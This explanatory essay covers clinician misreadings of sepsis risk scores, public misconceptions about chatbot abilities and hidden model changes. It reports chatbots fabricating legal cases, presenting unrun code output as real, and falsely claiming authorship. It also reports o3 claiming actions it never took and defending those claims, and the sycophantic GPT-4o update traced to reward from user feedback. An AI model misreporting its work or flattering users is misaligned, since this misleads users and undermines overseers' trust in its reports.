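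Researchers can test for this by using only the scores given before the clinician first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues published an evaluation of how sepsis models perform before treatment begins. Wong and colleagues later did a similar comparison, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (which doctors use to assess how severe sepsis is). By this standard, the original model's performance fell below a moderate level.

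Epic released the second version in 2022, replacing the original statistical formula with a large set of decision trees and letting each health system adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues report that the revision addressed the earlier methodological concerns. When they excluded predictions made after the first sign of clinical suspicion, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. In the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted. The new version outperformed the old one at all four sites.

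These results are encouraging, but the test had two limitations. The definition of sepsis still required cultures and antibiotics, so the test left out patients with sepsis that clinicians never treated. The model was also already issuing alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that then counted as confirming sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

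Tuttle and colleagues, who used the version without local adjustment, were less impressed. They found an AUROC of 0.86 when they scored each stay as a whole, but only 0.62 when they assessed every prediction over the following eight hours. In both studies, most alerts were false. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

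### Is it enough to know how reliable the score is?

Sendak and colleagues argue that clinicians don't need to understand how a model works. Doctors rely daily on laboratory tests whose workings they couldn't explain. They know how often a test misses a disease or gives a false alarm, and they trust regulators to hold laboratories to standards. Medicine also uses treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. On this view, doctors should treat a sepsis model like any other test and spend their time on the patient rather than the software.

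The comparison is persuasive when it comes to how a model computes its score. A doctor who could follow every step of a neural network's calculation would still not know that one in eight alerts at Michigan is correct, a figure that is more useful at the bedside. One TREWS user had a good question about reliability. He wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the model, and whether they resembled his own.

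But a risk score can depend on what clinicians have ordered, written down or usually done for similar patients, whereas a doctor's worry about potassium doesn't raise a blood potassium result. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this dependence. The pneumonia model would have had an excellent record on past patients while giving dangerous advice about those with asthma, and a doctor who knew that record would have been more likely to follow the advice.

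Whether a misreading matters depends on the decision. If a high score only prompts a nurse to open the patient's chart, it makes little difference whether she thinks the model uses thresholds. Some clinicians told Schwartz and colleagues that they needed no detailed explanation because the score was only one of many pieces of information. A misreading becomes dangerous when a doctor uses the number to withhold treatment, to confirm his own suspicion or to tell a family that a patient will probably die. For those decisions he needs to know what event the score predicts and by when, whether it is a probability, which of his own actions feed into it, and what treatment it assumes the patient will get, all of which he can know without understanding the calculation.

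Clinicians don't agree on what they want to see, either. The doctors in Brisbane found Q-ADDS scores arbitrary and would have preferred probabilities, while the nurses wanted recommendations for how to respond. A clinical nurse consultant there doubted that many clinicians think in probabilities at all. (Whether explanations and information sheets correct misunderstandings is a separate question, which experiments have tested.)

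Very little evidence links any of these misreadings to harm. In the interview studies, researchers asked groups of only 15 to 20 clinicians what they believed and did not follow their patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes. Blythe and colleagues cite reviews that found little evidence that hospital systems based on prediction models improve patients' outcomes. Misreading may be one reason, or the scores may affect care so little that misreading them rarely matters.

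The accounts that come closest to linking misread scores to harm are anecdotes. A nurse told Butler and colleagues about deaths in which staff had been treating sepsis but the patient turned out to have heart failure. She did not say that a score had misled anyone. Hospital records contain the scores and treatments, but not how clinicians interpreted the scores. If a patient with a low score receives antibiotics too late, the record alone can't show whether the doctor thought the score meant the patient was safe, never looked at it, or was busy with someone else.

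## What abilities do people wrongly credit to chatbots?

People often believe that a chatbot has looked up its answer, checked it or remembered an earlier conversation when it hasn't. Some chatbots can do these things, so the same belief may be true of one product and false of another that looks identical. A chatbot replies in fluent prose, which may include false statements about how it produced the answer, whereas a risk model gives a clinician only a number to interpret.

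### What the model does and what tools add

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that developers have fitted to a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model takes the conversation so far, calculates which word or part of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. It doesn't consult a store of documents. It often gets facts right because they appeared in the text used for fitting, but it produces invented facts by the same steps. The text used for fitting ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

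Other abilities come from ordinary software that developers put around the model. In a chatbot with web search, the model writes a search request in an agreed format, the software runs the search and pastes the results into the conversation, and the model continues from there. Running code works the same way. A chatbot can read a file because the software inserts the file's text, or the passages that seem relevant, into the conversation. It has no memory of earlier conversations unless the software saves notes or old conversations and inserts some of them into new ones.

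| What the user asks | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article at this web address | The model writes a plausible summary, perhaps guessing from the words in the address | The software fetches the article and the model summarises it |
| What does this program print? | The model predicts the output | The software runs the program and returns the output |
| Carry on from where we stopped yesterday | The model has only today's messages | The software adds notes from yesterday |

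A model without the tool sometimes replies that it can't do the task. Otherwise, its reply may look just like one from a chatbot that has the tool.

A chatbot can respond differently to the same request depending on whether search is on, so search on and search off are different modes. A user may think search is on when it is off, a mistake similar to typing without noticing that caps lock is on. A user may also know that search is on but wrongly believe that this prevents the chatbot from inventing things. Or a user may rely on a memory feature that the product has never had.

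### Why the text box hides the difference

Many chatbots display a short message while they search. The user can tell that no search took place only by noticing that the message never appeared, much as the MD-88 pilot would have had to notice a blank window. In many products the model also determines for each message whether to use a tool, so the mode can change several times in a conversation without a command from the user.

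*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot's abilities also depend on the product, the date and the subscription. In 2023, OpenAI released a tool for running Python code with its GPT-4 model. Paying subscribers had to switch it on at first, but it later became a default feature. A subscriber who had learned at the start of that year that ChatGPT couldn't run code was soon wrong. Someone who then got used to the tool would have been wrong to expect the same ability from another company's chatbot that used GPT-4 without it.

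Beliefs that underestimate a chatbot can cause trouble too. A user who thinks every conversation starts from nothing may mention an illness in one chat and be startled when it comes up in another. (Providers also replace the model behind an unchanged interface, which causes problems of its own.)

### Where people think answers come from

The Searchlight Institute asked Americans what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question, and 45% said it looks up an exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If either were true, somebody would have had to write or record a detailed answer before the chatbot could give it, so people who believe this have no reason to expect an invented court case.

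Many respondents may never have considered the question and may have guessed. The database answer is also less wrong for a chatbot that searches the web before replying. But smaller studies have had similar results. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which information retrieval was students' most common mental model of assistants like ChatGPT, and many students expected it to work by matching keywords.

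Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how laypeople form such theories. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and compared chatbots to familiar objects. All of these can mislead. For example, "machine learning" could suggest that a chatbot learns from each conversation as it happens, which is one of the misconceptions O'Brien and colleagues list. Focus groups can show how people reason, but not how common that reasoning is.

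Everyday use may make the database theory look right. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, *AI Usage*, 60% of respondents said they had used AI to look up the answer to a question, more than for any other task listed. They don't necessarily think that the chatbot looks anything up. But a model's answers to common questions are often correct, so a person who holds the database theory will see it confirmed many times before it fails. People keep believing the valve theory of the thermostat for the same reason.

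### What 500 conversations show

O'Brien and colleagues looked for misconceptions in what people type to chatbots. They started with a catalogue that grew out of a workshop in Copenhagen, where about 45 software engineering researchers described confusions they had seen among programmers. The catalogue separates mistakes about a particular product, such as expecting a chatbot without web access to open a link, from mistakes about language models in general. The general mistakes include assuming that a model can't be wrong about code it has just written, or that giving it more information always improves the answer.

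The researchers then examined WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models, without web search, file uploads, code execution or memory of earlier conversations. Anyone whose prompt relied on one of these was therefore asking for something the chatbot couldn't do.

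From 11,418 English-language conversations containing Python code, the researchers drew 500 at random. Two of them read 250 each and set aside 92 that turned out not to be in English or not about Python. They flagged 78 conversations as possible misconceptions, and after discussion at least two researchers agreed on 50, or about one in eight of those they could assess. Some of the 50 received more than one label:

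| What the prompt seems to assume | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can open web pages | 20 |
| It can find errors that appear only when a program runs | 14 |
| It can evaluate algebra | 7 |
| It can run a program | 4 |
| It remembers a separate conversation | 4 |
| It can produce images or other output that isn't text | 3 |
| It can use software on the user's computer | 3 |
| It can restrict itself to certain sources | 2 |
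| It has up-to-date information | 1 |
| It can delete information or clear the chat | 1 |
| It can take some other action, such as playing a sound | 1 |

The best evidence is for users wrongly believing that a chatbot can access the web. One user began a prompt with "from the data provided here", followed by a link that the chatbot couldn't open. Another asked for a program to predict which passengers survived the *Titanic* and linked to a well-known dataset. That dataset had probably appeared many times in the model's training text, so the model could write a suitable program without opening the link, and such a user would have good reason to think the chatbot had opened it.

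Other categories are harder to interpret. A person who asks a chatbot to remove all errors from a program may believe it will run the program, or may have found that this wording gets better results. Many users pasted in error messages from their own computers, which suggests they didn't expect the chatbot to run anything. Three other members of the team relabelled 29 of the agreed conversations and often disagreed with the first labels. Their agreement scores were between 0.43 and 0.50, where 0 means chance agreement, 1 is perfect and 0.8 counts as strong.

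A count of mistaken beliefs based on the logs could be too high or too low. Some users may have known the chatbot's limits and been testing them, so they shouldn't be counted. Others may have wrongly believed that every answer came from a database, but the count would miss them because their questions would look like anyone else's. O'Brien and colleagues found no strong evidence of mistakes about language models in general, and suggest that such mistakes may rarely show in a prompt. The logs also couldn't contain examples of people underestimating a chatbot's tools, because this chatbot had none.

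In interviews for an earlier study that O'Brien and colleagues cite, programmers described ChatGPT as running Google searches, but logs showed that web search was off.

### Mata v. Avianca: a "super search engine"

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" when he used it for legal research in early 2023, and he cited cases that didn't exist. Judge Castel's opinion that June in *Mata v. Avianca* describes what happened. Schwartz's client had sued the airline Avianca, which argued that he had sued too late. Schwartz needed federal cases to answer this, but his firm's research service had only limited access to them. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used but had heard about from his family and the press.

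He first asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT invented them. Unlike a search engine, which returns nothing when it finds no match, a language model continues the text with whatever is likely to come next, and a request for more cases is most likely to be followed by more cases.

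Schwartz had evidence against his theory, because he couldn't find the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he recalled thinking, and he supposed it might be unpublished or hard to access. Bill had explained away the sound of his parents' furnace in much the same way. Schwartz had also found two of ChatGPT's other cases in his firm's research service, which would have supported the idea that it was searching something.

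He also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. This reply could not verify the case, because the model produced it in the same way as it had produced the case. Looking up the citation would have shown that the Federal Reporter, the series of law reports that supposedly contained *Varghese*, has a different case at that place.

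It is less clear when Schwartz stopped believing that ChatGPT was a search engine, because he gave two accounts of when he asked it his question. His affidavit of 25 May strongly suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before one of his court filings. In a declaration of 6 June, he said that he asked after a court order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was false, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion.

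Castel found that these shifting explanations undermined Schwartz's credibility. He also rejected the claim that before 4 May Schwartz could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. Avianca's lawyers had written on 15 March that they couldn't find most of the cases, and in April the court had demanded copies. Schwartz's testimony about the search engine is therefore most plausible for his first days with ChatGPT, before anyone had challenged the cases. Castel concluded that by late April Schwartz was avoiding a truth he had strong reason to suspect.

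Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without having read any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed that his research was reliable. That assumption was wrong, but there is no sign that LoDuca had any belief about ChatGPT. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

### Invented citations since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, usually invented citations. The database listed 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them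 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

These figures imply that the database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since, with no further acceleration over the summer of 2026. Part of the growth could come from people looking harder for cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains much of it, because a better search should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. In Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, 299 of the 342 American cases up to October 2025 date from 2025.

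The database counts decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody caught. Charlotin says in his description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database isn't meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

An invented citation also doesn't show what the lawyer believed. He may have mistaken the chatbot for a search tool, known that it invents cases but filed the document unchecked because he was short of time, or signed a colleague's work, as LoDuca did. In most of Burton's cases, the courts treated the use of AI as "implied", so even the use of a chatbot was an inference. Ignorance has also become a weaker explanation since the publicity about *Mata*.

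Even when a lawyer's tool does search for sources, it can give false answers. Some legal research products retrieve documents and give them to the model before it replies. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that such products hallucinated, or presented false information as fact, at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but retrieval reduces the risk without removing it, because a model can still misread a document or add something that isn't in it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a university employee with a similar misconception, who believed that uploading a data file would prevent a chatbot from making false statements about the data.

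### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote the essays

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural sciences at Texas A&M University-Commerce, suspected his students of using ChatGPT. Inside Higher Ed reports that he pasted their writing into ChatGPT and asked whether the program had written it. In an email quoted by NDTV, he explained, "I copy and paste your responses in (ChatGPT)," and said it "will tell me if the program generated the content."

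Mumm may have thought that ChatGPT kept a record of everything it had written, or that it could recognise its own style. It had no such record. The memory features that some chatbots now have wouldn't have helped him either, because they normally cover the user's own conversations, not his students'. A model also can't reliably recognise its own style, because its output resembles the human writing that developers trained it on. When asked whether it wrote a text, it produces a likely answer, and "yes" may be likely whoever wrote it.

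A Reddit user showed this by giving ChatGPT Mumm's own email and asking the same question. According to Slashdot's *Professor Failed More Than Half His Class*, ChatGPT falsely replied, "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared," then undermined that claim by adding that it wouldn't have a record of helping somebody to draft an email.

Early news stories reported that Mumm had failed most of the class. Texas A&M University-Commerce said that no student failed or was barred from graduating because of the affair, though some temporarily received an "X" for incomplete work. The university also confirmed that it had cleared several students. Local radio station KETR reported that Mumm later reversed his position.

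Mumm's email is better evidence of a false belief than Schwartz's testimony because, like the *Royal Majesty*'s chart, it dates from before the trouble began, when Mumm had no reason to pretend. The email shows that he trusted ChatGPT's answer, but not how he thought ChatGPT worked.

Some people also expect a chatbot to remember their earlier conversations with it. One WildChat user asked the chatbot to redo "the previous programming problem you solved", which it could only have solved in a separate conversation. O'Brien and colleagues counted four examples of this expectation, but only this one was clear.

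The way chatbots are described may encourage such beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 470 American adults without expertise in AI either watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or watched no video. They then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings overall than any other group, and a second experiment with 604 people nine months later produced the same result.

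"Remembering" in this experiment could mean recalling an earlier conversation, keeping track of the current one, or having absorbed facts in training. Whether a chatbot can do the first depends on the product, but language models do the other two to some extent, so a high rating isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment does show that a few minutes of description can change what people think the same chatbot can do.

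### Reports of work that never happened

A chatbot's own replies can create or reinforce false beliefs about its abilities. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked what "75%" came to as an exponential. The chatbot wrote a short Python program to calculate it, then gave what looked like the program's output, beginning 2.117, although it had not run the program. The number is correct (*e* to the power of 0.75 is about 2.117), so checking it would only have strengthened the impression that the chatbot could run code.

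In 2025, the research organisation Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, including running code, to fulfil a user's request. When users challenged these claims, the model elaborately justified them, according to the passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote. A user who asks the model to confirm such a claim is therefore in Schwartz's position. The finding concerns a test version of one model, so it doesn't show how often later models do the same.

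A sentence such as "I ran the tests and they passed" is a poor indicator of what happened, because the model can write it whether or not any tests ran. The panel light at Three Mile Island at least depended on the signal sent to the valve, whereas the model's sentence need not depend on any event outside the conversation.

Chatbots can also mislead people about future work. A member of O'Brien's team knew of a user whose chatbot told him a task would take several weeks. He came back weeks later to ask how it was going. Many chatbots do no work between messages, so there was probably nothing to report. Unlike Schwartz, who could have looked up his citation in a law library, this user had no outside record to check, so waiting must have seemed sensible.

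## What happens when a chatbot's model changes without its users being told?

The user gets different answers from the same text box and has to guess why. The provider may have changed the model, but a harder question or chance can also produce a worse answer. Users have complained about large changes within days, but some smaller changes went on for weeks before the provider confirmed them.

### Four kinds of change

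Most people use a chatbot through a website or app, where the provider controls which models are available and often which one answers. Developers who build language models into their own programs use an application programming interface (API) and specify a model in each request. They can often choose a snapshot, a fixed version that the provider promises not to change.

| What changes | What a chatbot user sees | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
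|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The same name, and perhaps a release note | Yes, until the provider retires the snapshot |
| A router picks a model for each message | A longer or shorter wait, and sometimes a label | Yes, because the request names the model |
| Another model takes over at a usage limit or for safety | Sometimes a notice, sometimes only a different style of answer | Mostly, since a request over the limit normally fails instead |
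| The servers run the model wrongly | Odd or poor answers that come and go | No |

Routing and fallback to another model are indirect mode changes, like an autopilot's switch to altitude capture. An update is different because the user can't switch back to the old model. They may know which model is selected and still be wrong about how it behaves.

Developers have to choose a model's API name carefully, because some names refer to whatever version is newest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company released an updated GPT-4o to developers in March 2025 under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to add a fixed, dated version some weeks later. A developer who used "chatgpt-4o-latest" would also have received the next update.

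### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward a response for agreeing with them. The new signal and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the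 main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the software gives the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. GPT-4o's behaviour therefore changed three times in five days under the same name.

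OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Its release note of 25 April described better handling of memories and science problems and a model that was "more proactive". It didn't mention flattery, which OpenAI had not yet recognised as a problem. A duty to publish release notes would not have been enough here, because OpenAI couldn't warn users about a change it hadn't noticed. In its notes for August 2024, OpenAI had already written that it would like to describe exactly how the model's responses had changed, but that working out how to do so was still a research problem.

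After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed. On 6 June 2025, it withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week of use because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. The release notes list the snapshot's withdrawal but not its release.

### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's collection of models with GPT-5, which it called "a single auto-switching system". GPT-5 consisted of several models, including one that answered quickly and a reasoning model, which takes longer because it works through intermediate steps before it replies. A router chose between them for each message.

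According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept retraining it on data such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if neither model had changed.

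The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router, which chose between models, had been out of service for part of launch day and that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People who tried GPT-5 that day could easily have blamed the new model for the router's failure.

Paid users could manually select GPT-5's reasoning model from the start, but they had lost access to the older models. Particle.news' *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers* describes how, after complaints, OpenAI gave subscribers a setting that brought back GPT-4o and others. OpenAI also began changing the interface to show which model had answered. Because this label appears with the answer, it can help users understand a strange reply only after they receive it.

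In September 2025, OpenAI also started using the router for safety. If part of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, a reasoning model answered it. On 3 October, OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle these conversations. It said it would send them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. A user who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get an answer from GPT-5 partway through a conversation.

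OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* add that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". This is much weaker feedback than a cockpit's flight mode annunciator, which pilots can check at a glance, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. There is a reasonable case for switching without permission here, since a person in acute distress may be unable to compare models, but that doesn't explain why the screen couldn't show the switch.

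### Who should choose the model?

The best argument for routing is that most people don't choose a model at all, so they don't benefit from a better one listed in a menu. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users used reasoning models. With the router, the figure rose to 7%, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025). Routing can also send simple questions to a cheaper, faster model.

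However, the increase shows only that more people reached a reasoning model, not that the router sent the right questions there. Users also waited longer for those answers, and the same article reports that the router reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise instead of removing the router.

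On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing questions to reasoning models for users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Their questions now went to the fast model unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". The loss of daily users and the higher cost of running reasoning models suggest a commercial reason too.

Routing also makes it harder for users to learn from experience. Users who get a poor answer from a model they chose can try another one next time, but if a router chose the model, they don't know whether the question was too hard for it or the router misclassified the question as easy. Labeling each answer with the model that produced it would largely solve this problem without removing the router, so hidden routing is harder to defend than routing itself.

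Letting users choose manually has not clearly worked better. In August 2026, OpenAI gave its subscribers a slider to set how much thought ChatGPT puts into a response. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* doubted that the slider would help, because users had largely ignored the earlier menu.

The following month, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning on its Plus and Pro plans as well, but kept safety-related switching. It also warns Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" will not change the level of thinking. In 2025, a similar phrase was one of the official ways to reach the reasoning model. A user who learned that phrase then and still types it may wrongly believe he is getting a more careful answer.

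### When the servers are at fault

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers although Anthropic had not updated the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse on 29 August, and 16% of requests went astray in the worst hour, on 31 August.
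- On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error that occasionally made very unlikely words seem likely. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious mistakes.
- Another change that week exposed a bug in the software that selects each next word. To save time, this software used an approximate search for the most probable words, and the search sometimes returned completely wrong results.

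The last fault was especially confusing because it depended on unrelated details, such as which calculations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, while the routing fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected. But the errors were not independent. Once a server of the wrong kind had handled a request, the user's next messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

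Developers who used the API could not avoid these faults by naming a snapshot, because the servers ran even the correct model badly. The share of requests that were misrouted did vary by provider, however. It was at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic wrote that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this claim from the report, but its detailed account of the company's mistakes makes the claim more credible than a bare denial.

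### Fallbacks and hidden settings in 2026

ChatGPT has also switched people to smaller models when they used it heavily. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers in mid-2026 could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which a "mini" version answered until the limit reset. Most subscribers would rarely reach that limit, since it allows a message every 67 seconds for three hours. Free users had lower limits that could vary with "system conditions", so they might be switched to the smaller model sooner on one day than on another, even if they used ChatGPT the same way.

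OpenAI replaced these fallback models in March, April and July 2026. It announced each replacement in its release notes and said the new model would not appear in the model menu, so users couldn't select it to compare its answers with the main model's. By contrast, in late 2025 Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, offered to switch users to a smaller model when they had used 90% of their allowance, so they knew about the change before it happened.

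In another case, the model stayed the same but spent less time thinking. ChatGPT lets subscribers choose how long a reasoning model should think. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the settings for GPT-5.2 because users seemed to prefer faster responses. By mistake, it also shortened "Extended", the setting for people who wanted more thought. It restored the old level on 4 February and explained the error in a note that day. For 25 days, subscribers could know which setting they had chosen and still be wrong about how long the model would think. Anyone who complained that the answers had become hastier would have been right, even though the model and the setting still had the same names.

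A provider can also change the model behind an existing conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026 and GPT-5.2 in June, it moved existing conversations to newer models. A user who reopened one would see the earlier model's answers, but a different model would write the next reply. OpenAI described these moves in its public release notes, but a person who doesn't read them could easily miss the change.

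Even a correct name may refer to more than one model. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced "GPT-6" to the ordinary chat version of ChatGPT. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans received GPT-6 Sol, free and Go users received GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. Two friends comparing their experiences of "GPT-6" may therefore be describing different models.

### Can outsiders detect a hidden change?

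Asking a chatbot the same questions over time can reveal that its answers have changed, but it is harder to tell what the change means. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) showed both by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the study's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

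Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. Neither version worked out whether the numbers were prime, so their scores would have been reversed on a list of numbers that weren't. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail when the researchers ran the entire response as code, even if the code itself was correct.

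In a later edition, Chen, Zaharia and Zou added numbers that weren't prime, and the fall shrank to one from 84% to 51%. The objection shows that behaviour can change greatly without a matching loss of ability. But such a change still matters to users. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's responses directly would have found it broken in June, however good the code was. (Why an update can harm someone who had learned the old model is a question for the next section.)

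*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a different kind of test, which checks whether an API is serving the model its provider says it is. It works best for models whose developers have published them for anyone to run, such as Meta's Llama models. The tester runs a trusted copy, sends the same prompts to the copy and the API, and collects several responses from each. Language models choose words partly at random, so even identical models will give different responses. The test therefore compares the two sets of responses as wholes.

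It does this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let *k* be a score for how similar two responses are. The squared discrepancy is the average *k* for pairs of responses from the trusted copy, plus the average *k* for pairs from the API, minus twice the average *k* for pairs with one response from each. If the API and the trusted copy run the same model, responses should be as similar across the two sources as within each, so the result should be close to zero.

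Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The trusted copy answers "blue" six times out of ten and "red" four times, while the API answers "blue" twice and "red" eight times. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the average of *k* is 0.52 for two answers from the trusted copy, 0.68 for two from the API and 0.44 for one from each. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32.

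To find out whether 0.32 is more than chance would produce, the tester can randomly divide the 20 answers into two groups of ten, many times. About 17% of these divisions would be at least as uneven as the real one. This is weak evidence of a difference, so a useful test has to combine results from many prompts.

The test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten responses per prompt. They then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave responses that differed detectably from those of Meta's published versions. The test shows only that the output differs, not that a company is cheating. A provider may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or use slightly different software.

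The test is less useful for ChatGPT or Claude, because outsiders have no trusted copy of either model. Outsiders can save responses and compare them with later ones. This may show that something changed, but not whether the provider has substituted another model.

This kind of testing also has trouble detecting changes that affect only some requests. If a share *s* of the responses comes from another model, the squared discrepancy is *s*² times what it would be if all of them did. At 16%, the peak of Anthropic's routing fault, a tester would need roughly 40 times as many responses as for a complete substitution, and at the initial 0.8%, more than 15,000 times as many. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests based only on text struggled with partial substitution. Tests that used the model's probabilities for each word worked better, but many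 providers don't reveal these.

### Do users notice?

Users noticed the April 2025 update quickly, and OpenAI acted after monitoring their feedback for two days following the release. But the users who had tried it before the release had mostly seemed to like it. One explanation is that flattery is pleasant in a single response and becomes obvious only after several days, or after people compare their conversations in public. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether time or public comparison mattered more.

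The Claude faults are better evidence that complaints can reveal what a company's tests miss. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the complaints it always receives. Since the first fault affected fewer than one request in a hundred, some early complaints were probably about ordinary bad answers. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers.

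Chance alone will lead some people to suspect a change. If a chatbot fails one task in ten, at random, and never changes, a person who gives it 200 tasks has about a one in six chance of seeing three failures in a row. Among a million such people, more than 160,000 would have a bad run that looked like a sudden decline. In July 2023, when users were complaining that GPT-4 had become worse, OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied it and suggested that people notice more flaws as they use a model more heavily.

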